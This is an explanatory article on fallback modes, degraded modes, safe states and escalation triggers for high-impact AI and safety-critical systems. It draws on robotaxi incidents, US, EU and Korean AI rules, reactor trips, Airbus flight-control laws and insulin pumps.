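# Fallback modes and escalation triggers for high-impact AI systems

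## What fallback, degraded mode and escalation mean

A fallback is a planned arrangement that takes over when normal operation can no longer be trusted, and a trigger is the measurable condition that activates it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and road transport have long used both. They now matter for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. EU law has a related category, "high-risk" AI, and legislators have begun to ask for something like fallbacks without specifying when those fallbacks must take over. Driverless taxis are good first examples because their failures happen in public and regulators have records of them.

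On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis there, had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In doubtful cases the software also sends remote staff a request to confirm the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also concedes that confirmation requests spiked, that a backlog built up, and that the delays added to the congestion.

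SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a harsher account, in which more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

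No part had to break for this to happen. The confirmation check dated from the company's early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. It failed because so many cars needed it at once. The failure raises the question of what a car should do while it waits for an answer, whether that is to stay in the lane, cross anyway or find a kerb. It also raises the question of when someone should clear the whole fleet off the streets, which could depend on the minutes of delay, the number of unanswered requests or the number of dark junctions. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders cannot work out how large an outage would overwhelm the staff.

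### The terms

A fallback can be a simpler program, a person, a fixed rule or a complete stop, but it has to be planned. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026), a conceptual paper from operations research, calls it "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". By that standard, Waymo had a fallback for a single junction with its traffic lights out. Its fleet-wide pause looks more improvised, because the company attributes it to the length of the outage and officials' appeals to stay off the streets, and gives no measured limit for triggering a pause.

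The **operating domain** is the set of conditions in which a system has been shown to work and is permitted to run. The conditions shown and the conditions permitted can differ, and the description of either can leave out something important. Waymo's engineers had designed for the situation at each dark junction in San Francisco. But a domain that lists kinds of junction omits how many cars may need remote help in the same hour, which was the condition that changed.

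A **degraded mode** is a defined way of continuing with fewer functions or tighter limits. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle-engineering company, defines each mode by its operating domain, the behaviours the vehicle must be capable of, and a minimum equipment list, which names the subsystems that must be free of faults for the vehicle to run in that mode. Engineers can combine different versions of the three to cover a fault or bad weather. For example, a car whose long-range sensor has failed might have a mode limited to slow streets in dry conditions. A car that drives worse because dirt covers the sensor is not in a degraded mode, since nobody has set its limits or tested it within them. Regulators can also impose such a mode. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the state's updated rules let its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict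 an operator's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it.

A **safe state** is a condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. For a road vehicle, this usually means standing still. CCAM Taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a European glossary of automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Newer texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance for UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and may do so in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

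Some of those places are much safer than others. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore separates the state that a vehicle can attain, given the limits of its own driving software, from the state that one should expect of it, given only the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If a car stops in a live lane beside an empty shoulder because its software cannot plan a path to the shoulder, it has reached the attainable state but not the expected one. A rule that requires only the attainable state holds vehicles with weaker software to a lower standard. The safety of a state also depends on how many systems enter it together. One robotaxi stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but 1,500 of them, as in the blackout, hold up ambulances.

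Choosing the wrong safe state can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent later found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident and that it stopped after hitting her. But the software classified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car then drove on towards the kerb instead of making an emergency stop, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, but in this case the safe state was to stay put. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make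 a car pull over when it should have remained stationary. This was a systematic failure because every copy of the software had the fault, unlike the random failure of a worn part.

In that crash, the vehicle carried out its fallback, but the signal that selected it was wrong. The term **trigger** therefore needs an exact definition. It is a measurable condition that, when met, requires a stated change of mode or an escalation. **Escalation** means passing a decision or control to a person or body with more authority or competence. It can concern a single decision, as when a car at a dark junction sends a request to remote staff, or the whole system, as when a safety committee reviews a series of incidents. The **return criterion** is the condition that must hold before normal operation resumes.

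### Alarms, refusals and pauses

An alarm informs somebody and leaves the response open, whereas a trigger settles the response in advance, though people often confuse the two. California's rules for driverless cars include both. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Such a call is an alarm because the rule does not fix what the company must do after responding. The same officials may also send an electronic request that obliges the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and a company whose cars violate the restriction risks its permit. That request is a trigger because the condition, action and time limit are all fixed beforehand. Some cases are borderline. A warning that must go to a named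 manager, who must decide by noon whether to suspend the system, counts as a trigger because the escalation is compulsory, even though the outcome is open.

A system refuses when it declines to act, which ends its part in a matter and leaves the person affected to find another way. (Refusal here does not mean an agency turning down an application.) A system escalates when it passes the matter to someone who can settle it. A chatbot asked a medical question could refuse to answer, or it could escalate by connecting the caller to a nurse. During the blackout, the cars' requests did go to people with the authority to answer them, but for a car waiting in a backlog the effect was the same as a refusal. An escalation therefore needs a default for the time until somebody replies, and that default needs to be different in an emergency than in normal conditions.

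After a pause, a system resumes operation once the return criterion is met. Withdrawal from service takes away the permission or the product, so returning requires new approval. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, which is withdrawal. Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026 have so far led to pauses, and they show how important the return criterion is.

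Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* found in federal records that by the following May its cars had driven into closed highway work zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's Field Safety Committee suspended highway driving in Phoenix, and Waymo then paused it everywhere and filed a recall. Freeway driving resumed city by city that summer, starting with Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Whatever test Waymo applied before resuming freeway driving did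 not catch the kind of failure that had caused the pause.

The new order also has a return criterion. It stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions", a department spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Those actions concern construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the DMV has given no timeline. As the press has described it, the criterion covers specific skills but sets no amount of evidence, such as a number of closures that the cars must handle without error. That leaves the DMV room for judgement, but the company and the road crews have to guess how much proof is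 enough. Meanwhile the cars run in what amounts to a degraded mode, driverless on surface streets and allowed on freeways only for tests with a trained specialist aboard.

### The four parts of an arrangement

Any arrangement of this kind has four parts: a signal that a person or system monitors, a threshold at which the signal triggers action, the action, and a person or component with authority to take it. Dai and colleagues propose nearly the same scheme under the name "signal-trigger-action authority loop". The table shows these parts for the cases so far.

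| Case | Signal | Threshold | Action | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dark junction, December 2025 | Doubt about the safest choice | Set inside the software | Request confirmation | Remote staff |
| Whole fleet, December 2025 | Length of the outage; officials' appeals | Judgement | Park, then return to depots | Waymo |
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | Type of impact | Side or frontal | Pull over, or stop in place | The car's software |
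| Phoenix work zones, 2026 | Entries into closed zones | Judgement | Suspend freeway driving | Waymo's Field Safety Committee |
| California freeways, November 2026 | Repeated entries after earlier fixes | Finding of "imminent hazard" | Bar driverless cars from freeways | California DMV |
| Emergency scene | Electronic request | One request | Leave or avoid the area within two minutes | Emergency officials |

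The threshold column is the weak one. The emergency request is the only case where an outsider could easily check afterwards whether the condition had been met and whether the action came in time. Judgement is useful because nobody can list every hazard beforehand, but a threshold that rests only on judgement is hard to audit, and acting on it is easy to put off.

The DMV's authority ends at the state line, so robotaxis stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin only because Waymo chose to restrict service there too. During the blackout, the remote staff had the authority they needed but too little time to use it.

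Dai and colleagues suggest arranging the actions in escalating steps. When a signal breaches a hard threshold, the system's range of permitted actions narrows. If the breaches persist, it reverts to a more conservative way of operating, and if the high-risk state lasts, a human must authorise each action before the system commits to it. Every escalation is logged with the state, trigger, action and reason. The paper does not test this design in the field, and the San Francisco blackout points to a problem with the last step, which sends people the most work when the most systems are in trouble. The paper does include human workload among the factors a threshold has to balance, along with missed problems, false alarms and slow detection. In response to the blackout, Waymo is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This will reduce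 the number of requests to staff, but the cars will depend more on the software being right without human help.

### A benefits agency

Driving examples make some of this look easier than it is, because a car can at least stop. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a welfare agency's model receives 2,000 benefit claims a day. It escalates 200 to caseworkers, who can handle 250, and decides the other 1,800 itself. Of those decisions, 2% are wrong, or 36 a day. A separate audit team re-checks a random 100 of the model's decisions each day without using any of the caseworkers' capacity.

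In this example, a wrong decision costs 20 times as much as a caseworker's review. Measured in reviews, the 36 errors a day cost 720 and the 200 reviews a day cost 200. A wrongly refused claim and a wrongly paid one count as equally bad here, though a real agency might weigh them differently.

The agency sees the 2% error rate only through its audit, which at that rate finds an average of two wrong decisions a day. The other 34 go out to claimants undetected.

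The four parts apply both to single claims and to the system as a whole. For a single claim, the signal might be the model's confidence in its own answer, with the threshold set so that about 200 claims a day fall below it. The action is to send the claim to a caseworker, who has the authority to decide it. For the whole system, the signal might be the number of errors in the daily audit. The agency would still have to choose how many errors are too many, what changes when the audit reaches that number, and who may order the change.

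The caseworkers can take 50 more claims a day, so they reach capacity when the share of escalated claims rises from 10% to 12.5%. At 15%, the model sends them 300 claims a day and the unread backlog grows by 50 a day, much as the requests from cars at dark junctions built up.

The agency also cannot treat switching the model off as a safe state. Caseworkers would have to handle all 2,000 claims a day but have capacity for only 250, so 1,750 more households would join the queue every day, some of them without money for rent. A degraded mode could work better, with the model still granting claims but caseworkers reviewing every refusal it proposes. Because caseworkers would still receive the usual 200 escalations a day, this mode works only if the model proposes no more than 50 refusals a day.

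## What the law requires of high-impact AI

The United States, the European Union and South Korea each have rules relevant to fallbacks. The American rules cover only the federal government's own use of AI, so they do not apply to companies such as Waymo. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited as M-25-21.

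Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights or privacy, on access to critical government services or things like housing, credit and jobs, on health and safety, on infrastructure, or on strategic assets such as classified information. OMB also presumes fifteen categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the movement of vehicles and robots, the identification of criminal suspects, decisions on government benefits and screening for federal jobs. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition has to explain that in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

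Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The fail-safe requirement is one sentence in the human oversight practice. Agencies must ensure that the AI has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". OMB does not define "fail-safe" or explain what makes one appropriate. Under the second condition, an agency that has never kept a backup could argue that adding one is inconsistent with its existing practices.

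The monitoring duty comes closer to describing a signal. Agencies must test their systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes to its data or setting, which covers drift. If it finds a problem, the agency must apply "appropriate mitigations". People affected by a decision must also have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An appeal is an escalation that the affected person starts. At the hypothetical benefits agency, where 34 wrong decisions a day go out undetected, appeals may be the only way the agency learns of most of them.

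The memo gives agencies two separate duties to stop using a high-impact system. They must have a plan to discontinue a system that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until they have brought it into compliance, and they must "safely discontinue" a use that does not comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that the practices were in place, so a system without an impact assessment had to stop that day even if it was accurate. The memo does not specify when an agency must stop using a system that has complete documents but a rising error rate.

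Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after a written risk assessment, if following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a missing fail-safe cannot use it to force an agency to act.

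### The April 2026 deadline

The government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor replied that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had moved four uses out of deployment. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring protocols for that use as in progress and its independent review as incomplete. Several departments, including Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

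Other agencies changed how their systems were classified. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot assistants at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the required practices. Homeland Security published its update in July, months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), its border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguard entries it had filled in. The department's immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and also removed its safeguard entries. Some reclassifications may be correct, since an office assistant does not obviously decide anyone's rights, but classifying the plate reader as a pilot does not reduce how often it misreads plates.

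The published data contain little about fail-safes. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's consolidated file for 2025, lists 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 of them and one in progress for 81. They answered "not applicable" for 10 and gave no answer for 317. The missing answers are weak evidence of missing fail-safes, because only fully deployed uses had to respond and the file may not include later updates. Even among the 128 uses with an answer, only 29% had a fail-safe in place. A "yes" also provides little information, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers the subject with one multiple-choice question about whether the use has an appropriate fail-safe. The form has no field for what the fail-safe does, what triggers it or who operates it.

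The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies another way to avoid the safeguards. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) that AI which screens résumés or recommends candidates is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and reaches a conclusion from it. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that such a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

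OPM does, however, require the agency to treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the record. A system's legal status therefore depends on how carefully people check its output, and their care can decline without any change to the software. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. An agency whose reviewers can no longer keep up would have to start applying the minimum practices, including the fail-safe, just when it has the fewest people to do so.

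The memo was still in force when OPM wrote its guidance, and it takes precedence wherever the two conflict. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, public benefits and policing. They also include certain AI in products, such as machinery and medical devices, that are already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

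Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". M-25-21 has no equivalent phrase. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but leaves the overseer to decide when to use it.

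One clause of Article 14 does amount to a complete trigger. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and bars a deployer from acting on any match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The signal, the action and the people with authority are all fixed in advance. However, EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, and these are some of the most likely uses.

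Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one option among several. The article also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That figure would make a natural threshold, but Article 15 does not require anyone to act when accuracy falls below it, for example when a provider declares 98% and a deployer measures 95%.

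Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. These deadlines do not specify an error rate at which a system must stop.

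Most of these requirements do not apply yet. Articles 14, 15 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply. Legislators postponed the dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and the national bodies that are meant to check compliance.

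### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has bound private companies since 22 January 2026. It uses the term "high-impact AI" for systems that can significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such systems to have a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as is technically possible, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of their safety work. A decree and government guidelines elaborate on these duties, but Article 34 itself does not mention a backup or a safe state, or specify a signal that requires the human supervisor to step in.

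The science ministry can order a business to stop or correct a violation. A business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

| Rule | Who must act | Signal | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, performance | Agency | Performance below "an appropriate level" | Discontinue until compliant | None stated |
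| M-25-21, minimum practices | Agency | A practice is missing, with no waiver | "Safely discontinue" | 3 April 2026 for existing uses |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Own judgement | Override or stop | None stated |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Deployer | Any match | Two people verify it | Before acting on the match |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to consider that there is a risk | Inform others and suspend use | Without undue delay |
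| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incident | Report to the authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Korea, Article 34 | Business offering the system | None stated | Supervise and manage risk | None stated |

None of these provisions sets a numerical level of performance at which a system must change mode.

### When the AI is the safety mechanism

Footnote 31 to M-25-21's fail-safe sentence gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve the action first would not be practicable, so the agency can omit that step, but it must still work out suitable oversight and accountability.

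This is sensible but limited. Suppose that a government laboratory has an AI system that detects gas leaks and shuts a valve. Waiting for human approval would defeat its purpose. But the system can fail by shutting the valve when there is no leak, which might waste an afternoon's work, or by missing a real leak, which could kill someone. Human approval doesn't help with a missed leak because there is no action to approve. An ordinary gas sensor would help if it closed the valve whenever gas exceeded a fixed limit, regardless of the AI's output. The footnote does not excuse an agency from installing one, but an agency could easily read it as settling the whole question of a fail-safe.

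Using the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act to halt the leak detector would leave the laboratory unprotected. A "safe state" would protect the laboratory only if the gas supply shut off before the detector did. Article 14 does not specify whether the laboratory or the software has to be safe.

Whether the detector counts as high-risk may also depend on how its provider describes it. The Digital Omnibus narrows safety functions to those the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance. On this reading, a detector sold as a way to save gas would have no safety function, even if the laboratory's staff relied on it for warnings.

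### When withdrawal does the harm

The benefits agency has the opposite problem, because people depend on the service continuing. Suppose that at the deadline it had everything M-25-21 requires except an independent review, which would take four working weeks. If the agency switched the model off until the review was finished, 1,750 claims a day would join the queue, for a total of 35,000. The word "safely" in "safely discontinue" might oblige the agency to avoid this, but OMB does not explain the word.

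Even in the degraded mode, with caseworkers checking every refusal, the model would grant claims without the required review, so the agency would need a waiver. It could probably justify one, given how stopping the model would affect its operations. But the memo does not require an agency with a waiver to limit the system in the meantime, so the same waiver would cover the model at full operation, including the refusals that nobody checks.

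Homeland Security's inventory may include a real case of harmful withdrawal. In September 2024, the Coast Guard began operating a high-impact tool for detecting people in distress in the water. It had retired the tool by July 2026, and FedScoop reports neither a reason nor a replacement. Retiring the tool was right if it missed too many people or gave crews false confidence. But if it worked and only lacked paperwork, people in the water may now be less safe, and outsiders cannot tell which was the case.

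Article 26 of the AI Act requires suspension even when suspension is itself dangerous. A hospital with reason to think that its triage software was creating a risk would have to suspend it and sort patients some other way. The hospital might not have another way ready, partly because Article 15 makes backups optional.

### Should the law set the threshold?

The best argument for open wording is that these laws cover many kinds of system. An error rate of 2% might be excellent for a tool that flags possible tumours for a doctor to examine, but intolerable for one that moves a robot arm near people. Rules for a single kind of machine can be more exact, such as California's two-minute limit for directing robotaxis away from an emergency, or the stopped state that UN vehicle rules describe. To be as exact, a general law would need a long list of numbers, some of which would soon be out of date.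 A uniform rule could also make a system more dangerous, as the footnote on safety mechanisms shows with prior human approval.

Precise rules also encourage avoidance. Agencies that faced a fixed deadline for "high-impact" and "deployed" systems moved some systems out of those categories. They might get around a fixed error rate in a similar way, for example by measuring it on easier cases.

However, open wording leaves the hardest work to whoever runs the system. The Federation of American Scientists argues that well-funded agencies may be able to build their own safeguards while poorer ones struggle, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes. A year after OMB issued the memo, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It is also hard to prove that an agency has broken a rule that requires only something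 "appropriate". NASA could describe its guardrails as proper while a required review was unfinished. Outsiders would have even less evidence for judging a fail-safe, because the only public information about it may be one multiple-choice answer.

High-impact systems vary too much for a single threshold, but a rule could still require each operator to set its own before deployment and publish it, along with the action that follows, the time allowed and the person who can order it. Existing rules provide much of the groundwork. M-25-21 requires agencies to support a system's expected benefits with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy. An agency could still choose a lax threshold, but critics could dispute it because it would be public.

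## Safe states and degraded modes in safety-critical industries

M-25-21 does not define "**fail-safe**", but engineers use the term narrowly, for designs in which a failure leads to a safe state. A lift's brake, for example, needs electric power to stay open, so in a power cut a spring clamps it shut and the passengers are stuck but unhurt. A fail-safe design works only if a safe state exists and the machine can reach it before anyone is harmed.

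A system that would be dangerous to stop has to be **fail-operational**, meaning that it keeps performing an essential function after a failure. For example, aviation regulators approve some twin-engine airliners for routes that take them three hours' flight on one engine from the nearest suitable airport, so the remaining engine must be able to run for that long. **Graceful degradation** means giving up functions in planned steps, starting with the least essential, rather than losing everything at once.

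ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, turns "before anyone comes to harm" into a quantity. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism is fast enough if

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose a steering fault could take a car out of its lane after 0.8 seconds and the monitor needs 0.3 seconds to detect it. The backup then has 0.5 seconds to take control. Stopping the car takes much longer, so the backup has to steer first and stop afterwards. Even a vehicle whose safe state is standing still therefore needs some fail-operational parts to reach that state.

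### A reactor trip

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, called a trip or scram, is the textbook fail-safe. In a pressurised-water reactor, the commonest type, control rods hang above the core from latches that need electric current to stay closed. The rods absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. In a typical design, a trip goes as follows:

1. Four separate channels of sensors measure quantities such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and coolant flow.
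2. Each channel compares its readings with fixed limits.
3. When at least two of the four channels show the same limit exceeded, the protection system opens the trip breakers.
4. The open breakers cut the current to the latches.
5. The latches release and the rods drop into the core under gravity, usually within two or three seconds.

A power failure at the latches has the same effect as step 4, so the reactor shuts down without any component having to diagnose the fault. US regulations require the protection system to fail into a safe state, or into another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. The two-out-of-four vote protects against broken sensors, since one faulty channel can neither cause a needless shutdown nor block one triggered by the other three.

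After a trip, however, a reactor stays in its safe state only if it is cooled. Radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% to 7% of full power and still more than 1% an hour later. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and over 30 after an hour. Pumps or natural circulation have to carry this heat away, so the cooling has to be fail-operational even though the trip can be fail-safe. On 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tripped as designed when an earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators, cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

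A trip can also fail in a way its design does not protect against. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers stuck shut when they received an automatic trip signal. Operators tripped the reactor by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, when an operator happened to trip the reactor manually at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The plant had restarted without anyone noticing the failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by tightening the return criterion, telling plants to review each unplanned shutdown systematically before restarting, both to find out why the reactor had tripped and to check that the safety equipment had worked.

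### Airbus control laws

An airliner in flight cannot reach a safe state in seconds, so Airbus designed its flight controls to degrade in steps. On the A320 family, computers translate the pilots' sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using rules that Airbus calls "laws".

In **normal law**, moving the stick forwards or back commands a load factor, the force in multiples of gravity that the aircraft and its passengers feel. Moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers keep load factor, pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) within limits. Too large an angle of attack makes the wing stall and lose lift. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets close to the wing's maximum lift without stalling.

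Losing one of the three air-data sources, which supply readings such as airspeed, normally leaves the aircraft in normal law because the other two can outvote it. Losing two puts the aircraft into **alternate law**, as do certain combinations of hydraulic and computer failures. Alternate law keeps the load-factor limit but removes the limits on pitch and bank. It also replaces the firm protections against stalling and overspeed with gentler corrections that the pilot can override, and after some failures even those disappear. The aircraft can now stall, though it still has a stall warning.

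In **direct law**, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick. All the protections are gone, and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand, adjusting the tail so that the aircraft holds its pitch without constant pressure on the stick. Further failures can trigger direct law, such as the loss of all three inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's attitude and motion. Lowering the landing gear in alternate law also triggers it, so that the pilot has conventional handling for the landing. If every flight-control computer fails, the crew can still keep the aircraft level with a mechanical trim wheel and the rudder pedals while they try to restore the computers.

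Airbus's arrangement withdraws an automatic function, such as stall protection, when the computers can no longer check the data behind it, and leaves the functions that need less information. Stall protection depends on sensor data, and software that acts on false data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software responding to a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

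Pilots have to know which flight control law they are in, because a pull on the stick that is harmless in one law can stall the aircraft in another. In alternate law, amber crosses replace the green limit marks on the main flight display, and pilots see a warning that protections are lost. In direct law, they also see an instruction to trim by hand.

The return to normal law can depend on a timed test. On the A330, a sudden drop in measured airspeed puts the aircraft into alternate law for ten seconds. If the reading has not returned close enough to its earlier value by then, alternate law stays on for the rest of the flight, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009. This prevents the controls from changing repeatedly, but the pilots also fly without normal law's protections even after the sensors recover.

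### Insulin pumps

Some medical devices measure something in a patient's body and adjust the treatment in response. The standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers these "physiologic closed-loop controllers" and uses the term "fallback mode" for the mode a device enters when a fault prevents normal closed-loop control. Automated insulin delivery for diabetes is the most widespread example. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it.

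If an automated insulin pump's glucose sensor stops sending readings, the algorithm has nothing to base a dose on. Continuing at the last calculated rate could be dangerous, because that rate may have been a brief response to a meal. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, sometimes within an hour or two. Stopping the pump is safer, but only for a limited time. People who use pumps have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so after some hours without delivery they risk ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

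Manufacturers have chosen different compromises. After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5 delivers the lower of its recent automatic rate and the background rate the user programmed for manual use. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G switches to a fixed "safe basal" rate based on the patient's recent needs. It stays at this rate for at most 90 minutes, then leaves automatic operation and returns to the programmed rate. Neither device can respond to meals or exercise in these modes, so the user has to check glucose and make some of the decisions.

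Omnipod chooses the lower rate because too little insulin causes harm more slowly than too much. When a designer cannot avoid every error, it makes sense to favour the one that develops slowly enough for someone to correct.

### Driverless vehicles and UN Regulation No. 185

Stopping seems a simpler fallback for a car than for an airliner. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that reducing a vehicle's motion also reduces the risk of an accident. That is true of most single cars on most streets. But *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE, the engineering standards body, as defining the minimal risk condition in terms of crash risk alone. Under that definition, blocking an ambulance, as stopped robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout, does not count against the stop. The same article cites a stricter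 definition of a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car stopped just past a blind bend on a fast road could meet SAE's definition but not this one.

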